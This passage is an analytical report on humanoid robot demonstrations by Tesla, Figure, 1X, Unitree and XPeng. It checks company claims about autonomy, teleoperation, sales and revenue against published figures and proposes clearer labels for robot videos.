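Musk has repeatedly told investors that Optimus matters more than Tesla's cars. In January 2025 he said it could bring in "north of $10 trillion in revenue". Later that year he projected that it might account for up to 80% of Tesla's value, and in December 2026 he forecast that it would eventually provide about 80% of the company's revenue. Tesla has so far earned no revenue from Optimus.

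It is easy to work out what the revenue forecast requires. In the third quarter of 2026 Tesla took in $28.05 billion, mostly from cars, which is about $112 billion a year. Suppose that the rest of the business never grows. Optimus would then have to bring in four times as much as everything else:

4 × $112 billion = $448 billion a year.

At $25,000 each, the middle of Musk's price range, that is about 18 million robots a year, or 18 times the capacity planned for the Fremont line. Subscriptions could reduce the number, while growth in the robotaxi business would raise it. Reaching the $10 trillion would take 400 million robots at the same price.

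Investors are already paying for some of this future. Tesla's market value was about $1.68 trillion on the day of the December meeting, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper. That is more than 500 times what Tesla would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of profit. The price also reflects hopes for driverless taxis and, perhaps, for a merger with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so it doesn't show how much investors value Optimus alone. Demonstrations don't reliably raise the price. Tesla's shares fell sharply the day after "We, Robot", when many observers found the taxi plans vague. They rose by more than 3% after the January 2025 call, in which Musk passed quickly over disappointing results and talked about robots and driverless taxis.

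How close Optimus must come to AGI depends on the jobs Musk has in mind for it. Carrying sheet metal to a welding line, one of the tasks he gave for 2025, doesn't require anything like human intelligence, but a robot that can babysit, teach and do "whatever you can think of" needs most of it, as well as reliable hands. At the December 2026 meeting, Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, combined with humanoid robots was the only path to a good future that he could foresee, and that it could bring a high income for everyone (*一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, 2026).

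So Musk's largest forecasts for Optimus assume that very powerful AI will arrive, and the robot is not evidence that it will. Seeing Optimus tend a bar was no reason to conclude that AGI was close. The delays are no reason to conclude that AGI is far away either, because worn gears, torn fingers and a shortage of data about physical movement have little bearing on how well an AI reasons.

A demonstration at the start of December 2026 blurred this distinction. Musk presented "Groktimus", a system that combines Tesla's vision technology for cars and robots with Grok, the AI model of SpaceX's xAI, and plays computer games live. The Korean newspaper report *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes the show as a display of general control technology for Optimus, and adds that foreign media linked it to the merger talks and wanted the technology verified. Reacting to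 a changing screen in real time does test the software, and some of that skill might carry over to a robot. But the AI plays a game by sending commands to a computer, so it doesn't have to grip anything and can fail thousands of times without wearing out a robot's hand.

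## Figure and 1X: promotional videos and what their labels say

Figure and 1X are developing humanoids that compete with Tesla's Optimus, and the public knows their robots almost entirely from video. Figure says its robots work without an operator. In early 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, exaggerated what they were doing at a BMW factory, but in 2026 Figure published much better evidence than the usual promotional clip. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, began taking orders for a home robot called NEO in October 2025 and admitted that people would control it remotely for some chores. Its customers were apparently still waiting for their robots in early December 2026.

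### Figure's "fleet" at BMW

In January 2024, Figure announced a commercial agreement with BMW covering the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After a first trial there, BMW Group said the robot could do two-handed tasks fully autonomously. It also said that no Figure robots were at the plant at that time and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any there.

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn, "We currently have a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations." Jason Del Rey of Fortune (2025) asked BMW what this involved. Steve Wilson, a BMW spokesman, replied that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at a time, and it was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours.

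The robot moved to live production sometime in March, still working alone at the same job. It took sheet-metal parts from a container and placed them on a fixture, where other machines welded them together. At the end of the month, Adcock posted a video of the work with the words "This isn't a test". A second humanoid stood idle beside the first, and neither company would tell Del Rey what it was for.

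Most people who read Adcock's post would have pictured a group of robots building cars for sale, but in February Figure's robot was still only practising. His wording can be defended if "end-to-end" means that a robot did its one job from start to finish, and if two robots taking turns count as a fleet.

Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) reports that Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage of the BMW deal. At a conference that June, he avoided saying whether the arrangement was a pilot or had commercial value, and talked about how much Figure learned from running robots every day. Figure had a great deal to gain from appearing to have robots already in commercial use, because it was then trying to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation of $39.5 billion, about fifteen times its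 valuation in February 2024.

Figure later reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that the deployment lasted 11 months, and that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. In the BMW press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka confirms that the robots contributed to the production of 30,000 cars, but gives the period as ten months. Assembly Magazine (2025) puts the number of robots at two.

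These totals can be checked against what Wilson said. Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. Figure describes "six months of daily runtime", which is about the same length of time. The hours therefore fit one robot working at a time, as BMW had said all along. Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, and the average time per cycle was

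1,250 × 3,600 / 30,000 = 150 seconds.

BMW's line required an 84-second cycle. The runtime may include practice and waiting for the line, so the robot wasn't necessarily too slow.

Figure gives a target of more than 99% for correct placement and a goal of no human interventions per shift, but it doesn't give the rates it achieved, which are probably the two numbers a factory manager would want most. It mentions "every intervention logged", so there must have been some. How often they happened matters because a robot that someone has to reset every hour saves far less labour than one that needs help once a month.

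BMW was nevertheless satisfied enough to bring in the next model, Figure 03, in 2026 for the harder job of picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them in a trolley for the assembly line. BMW also benefits from looking innovative, but its decision to continue is better evidence than a promotional video. Adcock's February 2025 claim was wrong about the timing by a few weeks and misleading about the scale, but he was right that the robot could do real factory work.

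### Sorting parcels for 200 hours

In January 2026 Figure released a model called Helix 02. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, subtitled "Full-Body Autonomy", describes a single network that turns camera images, touch and joint positions into movements for everything from the legs to the fingers. A faster network handles balance and a slower one reasons about goals.

Figure then posted a video in which a robot running Helix 02 tidied a living room. Elon Musk publicly asked whether somebody was operating it remotely, and Adcock replied that it was fully autonomous. Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores* notes that nobody had independently verified his claim. Even if Adcock was right, the robot was probably in a familiar room. Helix 02 needed training data from the place where it would work, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026),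 a Chinese report on its successor. So the video was some evidence that the robot was autonomous, but very little evidence that it could work in unfamiliar places.

A live broadcast in May was harder to dismiss. Figure set up a conveyor belt at its headquarters and planned to show its robots sorting packages for one eight-hour shift. Each robot had to find the barcode on a package, pick the package up and put it on the belt with the label facing down. When the shift ended without a breakdown, Figure kept going. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the company's count as roughly 249,560 packages in 200 hours, which works out at

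200 × 3,600 / 249,560 ≈ 2.9 seconds per package.

Human sorters average about three seconds per package, according to Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). Figure also staged a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern, Aimé Gérard. Gérard won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, according to My AI News' *Figure AI Humanoid Robot Narrowly Loses to Human Intern* (2026), and Adcock said that no human would ever win again.

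A live broadcast rules out most of the practices that make edited video unreliable, such as picking the best take or speeding up the footage. The robots swapped places to recharge, so the 200 hours apply to the conveyor belt and not to any single robot. Noqta names three robots, while Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, counts four.

Many viewers suspected a hidden operator anyway. The Rundown Robotics reports that some had seen the robots pause or touch their heads, much as the Optimus in Miami had done. Adcock answered that there was "absolutely no teleoperation", but the broadcast could not prove him right, since an operator could have been in another room. Still, the pace makes constant teleoperation unlikely. People usually work much more slowly through a robot than with their own hands, and operators would have had to match a warehouse worker's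 speed for more than eight days. An operator who stepped in for a few seconds when a parcel got stuck would be much harder to notice.

Adcock seems to have used "zero failures" to mean that the system had not broken down. Figure didn't report how often its robots misplaced a package. Machine Herald reported that Ayanna Howard, a roboticist, saw enough placement errors to call the demonstration closer to a "science project" than to technology ready for full-scale use.

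Viewers could have estimated the error rate themselves, which no short clip allows. If the robots misplaced 1% of packages and the errors were independent, the chance of seeing 300 correct placements in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

Someone who watched 300 packages (about 15 minutes) without seeing an error could be fairly confident that the error rate at that time was below 1%. But even a perfect score would apply only to this one task, at a belt that Figure set up itself.

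### What "zero-shot" meant in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure tested how well Helix 2.5 generalised to 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots' 56% success rate is more impressive than it sounds because the scoring was strict. To tidy a living room, for example, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to another Chinese report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure also counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

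The robot had already practised all three chores elsewhere, although the company's term for the test, "zero-shot", is easy to misread as meaning that it had never learned them. The homes were new to the robot, and so were the toys, towels and bedding, which Figure checked against its training data for those tasks. The result therefore shows that a robot can do a chore it has learned in an unfamiliar home, but not that it can work out a new one.

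Adcock (2026) also posted four hours of footage. In the part described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a robot fails to grasp the last item on the floor, changes its angle and tries again. Another folds four towels almost without error but takes more than five minutes. The footage is useful because it shows how a robot recovers from a mistake and how slowly the robots work.

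Even four hours can't be the whole test. 爱范儿 gives the full count as 237 successes in 420 attempts. The living-room job in the video took about a minute and a half, and if every attempt had been that short, all 420 would have lasted

420 × 1.5 / 60 = 10.5 hours.

The successes alone would have taken almost six. Figure must have selected what to show, unless it sped up the footage or showed several attempts at once. Selection matters less here than in an ordinary video, because the company also published the number of attempts. Those numbers come from Figure, and they would be much more convincing if an independent group ran the same test. Figure wrote, in a passage quoted by Token Runner, that "the point is not that general humanoid robotics is solved".

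### NEO and the person in the next room

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. Buyers could pay $20,000 or rent the robot for $499 a month, with a $200 deposit and delivery in 2026. The company's X post of the launch video has since had 69 million impressions.

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tested NEO before the launch. It nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, she writes in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it from another room. NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously, according to a Morning Brew report republished by Fortune (2025).

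1X was more honest in the launch video than this contrast suggests. Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer, pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes, NEO answering the door and NEO putting away dishes, as autonomous. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, replied that every action shown with on-screen text from the robot's AI planner was "100% autonomous". He hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but said he had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

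Labelling only the autonomous scenes leaves viewers to infer that a person was in control of the rest. Someone who sees a robot carrying laundry won't infer this unless they already suspect teleoperation. A caption on the teleoperated scenes would have told all viewers.

The company's product page has a similar problem. In October 2026 it stated that "NEO works autonomously by default" and that customers could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it didn't know. Both statements may be true, but how much the robot does alone depends on how many chores it knows. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reports that operators would do most tasks at first. If so, the robot would initially do only a small part of the housework autonomously.

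### Why 1X sells a robot that needs operators

The simplest reason for using remote operators is that customers want their chores done now. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, a business analysis, describes the early product as a mix of appliance, concierge and remote labour. The owner requests a chore in an app, and a trained operator takes over if NEO cannot do it, so the robot is useful from the first day even if its software is not very good.

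1X also gets a recording from each of these sessions to train the software, and customers' homes are far more varied than a laboratory. In *first humanoid home robot* (2025), a message to an AI education mailing list, Dave Touretzky calls the operators an interim strategy until 1X has enough data for real autonomy.

The rental price gives 1X a strong incentive to make the arrangement temporary. Suppose an operator in the United States costs $25 an hour. The monthly fee would then pay for

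499 / 25 ≈ 20 hours,

or about 40 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot itself. A household that wanted two hours of remote cleaning every day would lose the company money, so the business only works if the software takes over most of the chores or customers ask for little.

The operator sees the inside of the customer's home through the robot's cameras, and 1X describes the use of data from these sessions as part of a "social contract". Some customers will think this a fair exchange for help with the housework, but they can only decide if they know about the operator. Labels on videos of home robots therefore matter for privacy as well as for judging the AI.

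This business model also complicates forecasts. Strong NEO sales would show that people want a robot at this price, possibly one that human operators partly control. To judge how good the AI is, forecasters would also need 1X to report how much of the work its operators do.

### Still waiting for NEO

Mielnik (2026), writing in July on the Polish technology site CHIP, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). 1X had just shown new hands that can sense touch and control their grip. Vargas (2026) was impressed by the hands but thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores (*Home robots can already walk*).

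News reports that autumn were inconsistent about whether NEO had reached homes. On 25 October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра announced in a headline that humanoids had finally come to people's flats, though it described NEO as on sale and still controlled by an operator in a headset. Nine days later, Koetsier (2026) called the robot "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and wrote that Børnich had promised to get it into homes that year.

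There seem to be no reliable reports of customer deliveries by early December 2026, and no reviews by owners. 1X had promised deliveries in 2026, so it still had a few weeks to meet that deadline. Until customers have used NEO for some months, nobody outside 1X can say how often an operator takes over, or whether this is becoming less frequent.

Some of the company's employees do have a part of NEO at home. Koetsier describes a video in which a robot head, left over because of a factory defect, sits on some books and puts on *The Lord of the Rings* when somebody asks it to choose a film. The head already works as a smart speaker because this requires only software, a microphone and an internet connection. The example illustrates how far a robot's ability to converse can exceed its ability to handle objects.

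### Ten videos and their labels

On 28 October 2026, a year after NEO's launch, Token Runner checked how six robot makers labelled the robot's autonomy in ten videos. Three videos, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous. One, from the Chinese company AGIBOT, was partly labelled. Five had no autonomy label: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from the Chinese companies Unitree and UBTECH. Token Runner did not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. None of the ten had a label stating that a person was steering the robot.

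Figure claims autonomy on its page about Helix 02, and in September Adcock wrote that Helix 2.5 was meant to let a humanoid work in a new home "on its own". The "not checked" entry for 1X shouldn't be read as "not labelled". Børnich's reply to Brownlee shows that the company put its labels in the picture, as text from the AI planner, where a search of captions would miss them.

Ten videos are also too few to show what is normal in the industry, especially since six come from two companies. Nor does one video show how its maker usually labels videos, since Unitree had marked another post "Fully Autonomous" the month before.

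Figure did best in Token Runner's check, which measured disclosure. Token Runner didn't test whether the labels were true, so a company that falsely labelled a teleoperated robot "autonomous" would score better than an honest one that wrote nothing. The five unlabelled videos may show robots that nobody was steering.

### What a useful label would state

Token Runner wants every robot video to make clear who is controlling the robot. That is the right place to start, but it isn't enough. Figure's videos of Helix 02 in a living room and Helix 2.5 in homes would both be labeled "autonomous", although only the Helix 2.5 homes were new to the robot. A more informative label would cover four things.

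| What viewers need to know | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Operator involvement | "Powered by AI" | "A person steered throughout" or "a person took over twice in ten minutes" |
| Speed | No statement | "Shown at four times normal speed" |
| Number of attempts | "Real footage" | "Third attempt of five" |
| Whether the setting was new | "In a real home" | "New home and new towels, but the robot had practised folding" |

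A video's label needs to specify what any operator did, because a person may steer the robot, tell it what to do next or only rescue it when it gets stuck. It also needs to specify whether the room, the objects and the task were each new or familiar. Most of this fits in one caption for Figure's September test: "No operator. 237 successes in 420 attempts. Homes and objects new, chores practised elsewhere."

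A company could lie on this label too, but precise claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. In the BMW case, Wilson could state how many robots were working and at what hours, but Adcock could still argue about the meaning of "fleet". An employee, customer or visiting reporter who knew that a video took 50 attempts could contradict a label that listed five.

### The case for showing unfinished robots

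Developers have good reasons to show robots before they are ready. They need investors and early customers to finish the product, and 1X cannot collect data from homes unless people agree to live with an unfinished robot. Børnich could also fairly say that he had been more careful than most, since 1X told customers about its operators before taking their money. A company that hid its robots until they worked perfectly would also leave the public with a poor idea of how fast the technology was improving.

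Adcock's defence of video was more practical. Asked in June 2025 why Figure hadn't brought a robot to the conference, when Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics had, he called such events "a giant waste of time" because his staff and robots could be at the office instead. That is a reasonable way to run an engineering company, but Figure found a better way to let people see its robots eleven months later, when it left a camera running at its headquarters and let people watch for as long as they liked.

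None of these reasons justifies failing to disclose the operator, the playback speed or the number of attempts. A caption takes a minute to write, and it would not stop an investor from backing a robot that still needs help. The main drawback for the company is that some videos would look less impressive, but without the caption viewers may overestimate what the robot can do.

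## Unitree and China's public robot shows

In China, some of the biggest robot demonstrations are public events that companies stage together with the state, whereas Figure and 1X promote their robots mainly through videos they make themselves. China's national broadcaster puts humanoids in its New Year gala, and a government development agency in Beijing runs a half-marathon for them. The best-known company in these shows is Unitree, which Wang Xingxing founded in Hangzhou in 2016. It built its business on robot dogs and released its first humanoid in 2023.

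To sell shares to the public in August 2026, Unitree had to tell investors who buys its robots and what the robots cannot yet do. Few other robot makers have published anything as useful for comparing their shows with their business.

### The Spring Festival Galas

At the 2025 Spring Festival gala, 16 of Unitree's H1 humanoids danced with 16 human performers, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026). A year later, *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, called those routines "somewhat stiff".

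The 2026 show, on 16 February, was much more ambitious. Unitree sent 24 of its smaller G1 humanoids and one H2, which performed kung fu alongside children. According to Unitree's press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), the robots vaulted over tables, did flips more than three metres high and changed formation at up to four metres per second. Asia Society's *China 5* reports that three other Chinese robot makers also had machines in the programme.

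Unitree described the act as the first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoids. The trade site Dao Insights, in *Humanoid robots lead the show at China's Spring Festival Gala*, described the gala's robot routines as "tightly controlled and rehearsed". Both descriptions can be true. Unitree means that nobody steered the robots during the performance, but people had fixed the choreography beforehand, and a central system kept the robots in time with one another. As with Figure's videos, a caption could help by stating that the robots had no operator and that the routine, stage and props were all known in advance.

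Xinhua presented the gala as a national showcase, but it was also advertising for Unitree. In the 2026 prospectus for its share sale, Unitree reports that its first-quarter profit, excluding one-off items, fell from 84.8 million yuan to 40.3 million (about $6 million). It blames higher research spending and the cost of promoting its brand through the gala and other platforms.

### How a robot learns a backflip

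Engineers usually start with a recording of a person performing the move and adapt it to the robot's proportions. A simulated robot then attempts the move over and over on a computer. The software learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. One common form of the reward at each instant is

r = exp(−d²/σ²),

where d is the distance between the robot's pose and the recorded pose, and σ sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match earns 1, whereas a robot that is off by 2σ earns only about 0.02. If the simulated robot falls, the attempt ends and it earns nothing more, so the software also learns to stay upright.

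Unitree says in its prospectus that it runs many such simulations in parallel and models the physical robot's dynamics closely, so that a skill learned in simulation also works on the real machine. Developers commonly also vary the simulation at random, for example by making the floor more slippery or the robot heavier. A controller that works across these variations is more likely to work on a real stage.

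During the performance, the robot moves through the planned poses in order. Many times a second, the trained network compares the next pose with the robot's actual joint angles and tilt, then adjusts the motor commands. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the hips and arms can compensate.

These corrections can look surprisingly human. In Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent described using a foam-tipped broom handle to push a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The robot staggered back, swung its arms forward "as if it's reaching out to me for help" and recovered its balance. The arm movement was probably just part of how it regained its balance, but Vincent, who has written about robots for years, was awestruck.

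A robot can keep its balance and still drift out of position. If each step carried it one centimetre too far to the left, it would be two metres off after 200 steps and could miss a table it was supposed to vault over. For the 2026 gala, Unitree combined measurements from the robots' own bodies with laser scans of their surroundings, and trained the robots to correct their positions without interrupting the routine. This was a real technical advance over replaying a dance without correcting these errors.

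Vincent credits the director of robotics at the chip company NVIDIA with the phrase "blind gymnast" for a robot that can do a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to its surroundings. The phrase is slightly unfair to the 2026 gala robots, which used laser scanners to find their positions on the stage. But they did not have to recognise an unfamiliar object or work out how to hold it. They gripped martial arts props that Unitree had chosen, in a routine it had rehearsed.

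A flip is also unusually easy to learn in simulation. The only objects that matter are the robot and the floor, and engineers know the robot's exact weight and dimensions. They also have a recording that shows the correct position at every instant. But a robot clearing an unfamiliar kitchen table has to find out which glass is full, how slippery it is and whether the plate beneath it will move, and no recording exists of the correct movements for that table.

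People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for them. The investor Stephanie Zhan said at a conference covered by Fortune (2025), "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard." She was paraphrasing the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who noted in the 1980s that computers did well on intelligence tests but struggled with much simpler physical tasks.

### The Beijing half-marathons

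The half-marathons are better evidence than the galas, because the public can see the failures. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, also known as E-Town, held its first race in April 2025. Only six robots finished, out of 20 starters according to UNB's *Beijing race* (2026) or 21 according to Smithsonian Magazine. Many of the others fell repeatedly, lost their heads or spun out of control.

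The second race took place on 19 April 2026, and the results were startlingly better.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 or 21 | More than 100 |
| Winning time for 21.1 km | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Top speed of Unitree's fastest humanoid | Just over 18 km/h | 45.6 km/h |

The 2026 winner was more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner and beat the human world record by several minutes. The course was also harder, with more bends and slopes, according to China Daily (2026). The winning times show only how fast the best robot was each year, so they are weak evidence of how dependable the average entrant was. The share of robots that finish would be a better measure, but a 2026 figure to compare with the six finishers of 2025 is hard to find.

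About 40% of the robots in 2026 navigated by themselves and people remotely controlled the rest, according to *Humanoid Robot Sprints Past Human Half-Marathon World Record* (2026). The organisers multiplied the times of the remotely controlled robots by 1.2. This decided the race, because the first robot across the line was a remotely controlled machine from the Chinese phone maker Honor, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds (CGTN, 2026). Its adjusted time was

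48 min 19 s × 1.2 ≈ 57 min 59 s,

so the title went to another Honor robot, which had navigated autonomously in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. To win, the remotely controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes. The organisers wanted to encourage autonomy, and the rule gave teams a strong reason to attempt it. All of the top three robots ran autonomously.

Honor's robot deserves credit for its navigation as well as its running. China Daily reports that the autonomous entrants had to work out where they were, plan a path and avoid moving obstacles using their own sensors. Nobody had scripted every step, though the task was narrower than driving a car through a city because the robots ran in a separate lane from the human runners.

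Much of the extra speed came from the robot's body. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, said the design had legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system (PBS, 2026). He hoped the cooling and the sturdier structure would be useful in industry. They may well be, but better cooling does not improve a robot's ability to understand its surroundings, such as a kitchen.

WYSU (2026) published a photograph of a robot crashing into a board just after it had crossed the finish line of a 21-kilometre course. One crash proves little about the field as a whole, but it shows that a robot can complete a course of that length and still fail to avoid an obstacle.

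Unitree reports a similar improvement. Its prospectus gives the top speed of its H1 humanoid as 3.3 metres per second in 2024, just over 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. Two days before its shares began trading, the company unveiled a robot named Superman, with a top speed of 12.66 metres per second and a standing high jump of two metres, according to Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). These figures come from Unitree, which also compiled the prospectus's list of "world records". But public races have shown the same trend across several manufacturers, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the progress in movement as publicity.

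Sun Zhigang, a spectator at the 2026 half-marathon, told the Associated Press that it was "the first time robots have surpassed humans". He was right about humanoids running a half-marathon, but cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and people don't take a car's speed as a sign of intelligence.

### Who buys the robots

The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 347% more than a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Chinese companies accounted for about 97% of them. Unitree, the star of the galas, came third with about 4,400, behind Shanghai's AgiBot with about 4,900 and UBTech with about 4,500.

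Unitree had led the market in 2025, when it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids and claimed 32.4% of worldwide sales. That implies a world total of roughly 17,000, close to what the industry shipped in three months of 2026. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sources, which may not count the same machines. According to Vincent, factories install about half a million ordinary industrial robots each year. At the latest quarterly rate, the industry would ship 66,000 humanoids in a year, or about 13% of that number.

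Shipments do not show what the robots do after they arrive. In the first nine months of 2025, research and education provided 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, a blog post that draws on the company's answers to the stock exchange. Another 17.4% came from commercial customers who used the robots for things like demonstrations and displays. That leaves 9% for everything else, including industry. Even the industrial revenue "mainly came from enterprise reception and tour-guide use", in a line from the prospectus that Tech Buzz China quotes in *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?*

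A large majority of the money came from buyers who wanted a humanoid for research or teaching, and much of the rest came from buyers who wanted to show it to people. Very little came from customers who needed a robot to do a job. This had apparently not changed much a year later. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, reported in October 2026 that Unitree's robots were still used mainly for commercial shows and research and had not entered production work on a large scale.

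News coverage can obscure this by treating all of a company's robots as one group. Xinhua wrote that Unitree's products were widely used for industrial inspection, security patrols and emergency rescue, as well as research. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, robot dogs do most of the inspection, checking power equipment and chemical plants for some of China's largest state companies. But a reader who had just watched the kung fu performance would probably picture humanoids doing this work.

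Unitree could fairly object that research counts as real use. A university that buys a G1 to test its own software gets a working machine. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Customers outside China provided almost 44% of the company's main revenue in 2025, so demand does not depend only on Chinese patriotism or official support. Tech Buzz China reports that university laboratories, rather than Unitree, produced many of the most impressive AI demonstrations on Unitree robots. If those laboratories learn how to make a humanoid do useful work, cheap Unitree machines will have helped them.

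### What Unitree told investors

Unitree's prospectus mixes bold and careful language about humanoids. In an opening letter to investors, Wang writes that the world is on the eve of a breakthrough in AI and robotics. He ends by inviting investors to help achieve "humanity's ultimate dream, AGI!"

Unitree is much more cautious in the risk section. It divides a robot's software into a "cerebellum", which controls movement, and a "brain", which interprets a situation and decides what to do. The company claims world-leading ability in movement, but admits that it had not yet put its own general-purpose model for the "brain" into its products on a large scale and was still testing it at sites such as its factory. It also warns that humanoids in general remain weak at fine manipulation and adapting to unfamiliar surroundings, and that public enthusiasm could fade if progress is slow.

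An investor who read this section would have known that the kung fu was evidence about the robots' "cerebellum", or motion control, but someone who only watched it on television would not. SRI's reports on Shakey were similarly candid, but in Unitree's case the same company produced both the performance and the caveats.

Investors were enthusiastic anyway. Unitree offered shares at 150.80 yuan each, and they closed the first day at 845. With about 404 million shares in existence, the company was then worth

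845 × 404 million ≈ 341 billion yuan,

or roughly $50 billion. That was about 200 times its revenue in 2025 and 27 times its valuation in a private funding round in June of that year. By 29 October the price had fallen to 666 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026), which was still more than four times the offer price.

Unitree is using much of the proceeds to work on the more general abilities its robots lack. It set aside about 2 billion yuan for robot AI models, out of the 4.2 billion it had planned to raise. Its research spending in the third quarter was three and a half times what it was a year earlier. 胡 (2026) reports in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that most of the increase went to AI models, computing power and new staff. If this work succeeds, fame from acrobatics will have helped pay for those abilities.

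### A bubble warning and continued support

On 27 November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned about a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 companies making them, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She wanted to prevent a flood of near-identical products from crowding out research.

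The agency was warning that too many companies were making similar robots, not that the technology was fake. In 2024 it had joined four other government bodies in calling for companies to explore humanoids that use large AI models, and Li said it would support work on core technologies.

Official support for the industry continued, and in some ways became more visible. The gala with four robot makers took place less than three months after the warning. In 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange's listing committee approved Unitree's application in 73 days, a record according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The article also reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, named robotics among three sectors that could become pillars of the economy. State-backed funds, including the China Internet Investment Fund, held shares in Unitree and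 so stood to gain from the listing.

State support had favoured movement from early on. In 2023 the industry ministry asked developers to build a humanoid by 2025 that could walk at 4 km/h and run at 9 km/h. Unitree's H1 passed the running target in 2024. Speed is much easier to specify and check with a single number than household work is, and it makes better television.

It is too early to say whether the planning agency was right. Shipments have more than quadrupled in a year, which does not look like a collapse. But in the third quarter of 2026 Unitree's profit fell 17% while its revenue rose 70%, and its prospectus warns that price competition could follow if demand from robot rental businesses weakens. Customers who hire a robot to draw a crowd may stop once people have seen one, much as the nursing-home residents lost interest in Pepper. Factories that depended on humanoids would be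 steadier customers, but Unitree has few of them.

### When XPeng had to prove its robot was a robot

Most of the mistakes in these cases come from believing too much, but the Chinese carmaker XPeng met with too much doubt. In November 2025 it showed a new version of its humanoid, IRON, at an event in Guangzhou. The robot crossed the stage with a smooth, swaying walk like a fashion model's, and many people who saw the footage thought there was a person inside.

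XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, responded with a video in which the covering on IRON's back was unzipped to expose the machinery. Staff also cut open the covering on one leg on stage, and the robot walked again with the metal parts visible. This was a good test of whether a person was inside, because a human leg could not have fit in the space the machinery took up.

The doubters were wrong, but they had reason to be suspicious. Tesla had introduced Optimus with a dancer in a robot suit, and IRON has a soft outer covering that hides most of its joints. People who have seen enough staged or unlabelled demonstrations may reasonably come to distrust all of them, and then an honest company has trouble getting anyone to believe a real advance because other companies have exaggerated.

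The cut showed that IRON was a machine, but not whether someone was controlling it remotely or whether it could do anything useful beyond walking. XPeng also gained from the dispute, because mistaking IRON for a human made the robot look impressive and the proof brought a second round of publicity. A year later, IRON was still not on sale. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., XPeng plans to begin training it for work in its stores in early 2027 and to release it to the public that spring.

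## Experiments on what people infer from a robot's appearance

Some people who saw XPeng's IRON walk thought there was a person inside. A more common mistake may be to credit a robot with a person's abilities while knowing it is a machine. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that a robot's appearance shapes what people expect it to do and how smart they expect it to be. His rule for designers is that the robot must meet or slightly exceed those expectations, or people won't accept it.

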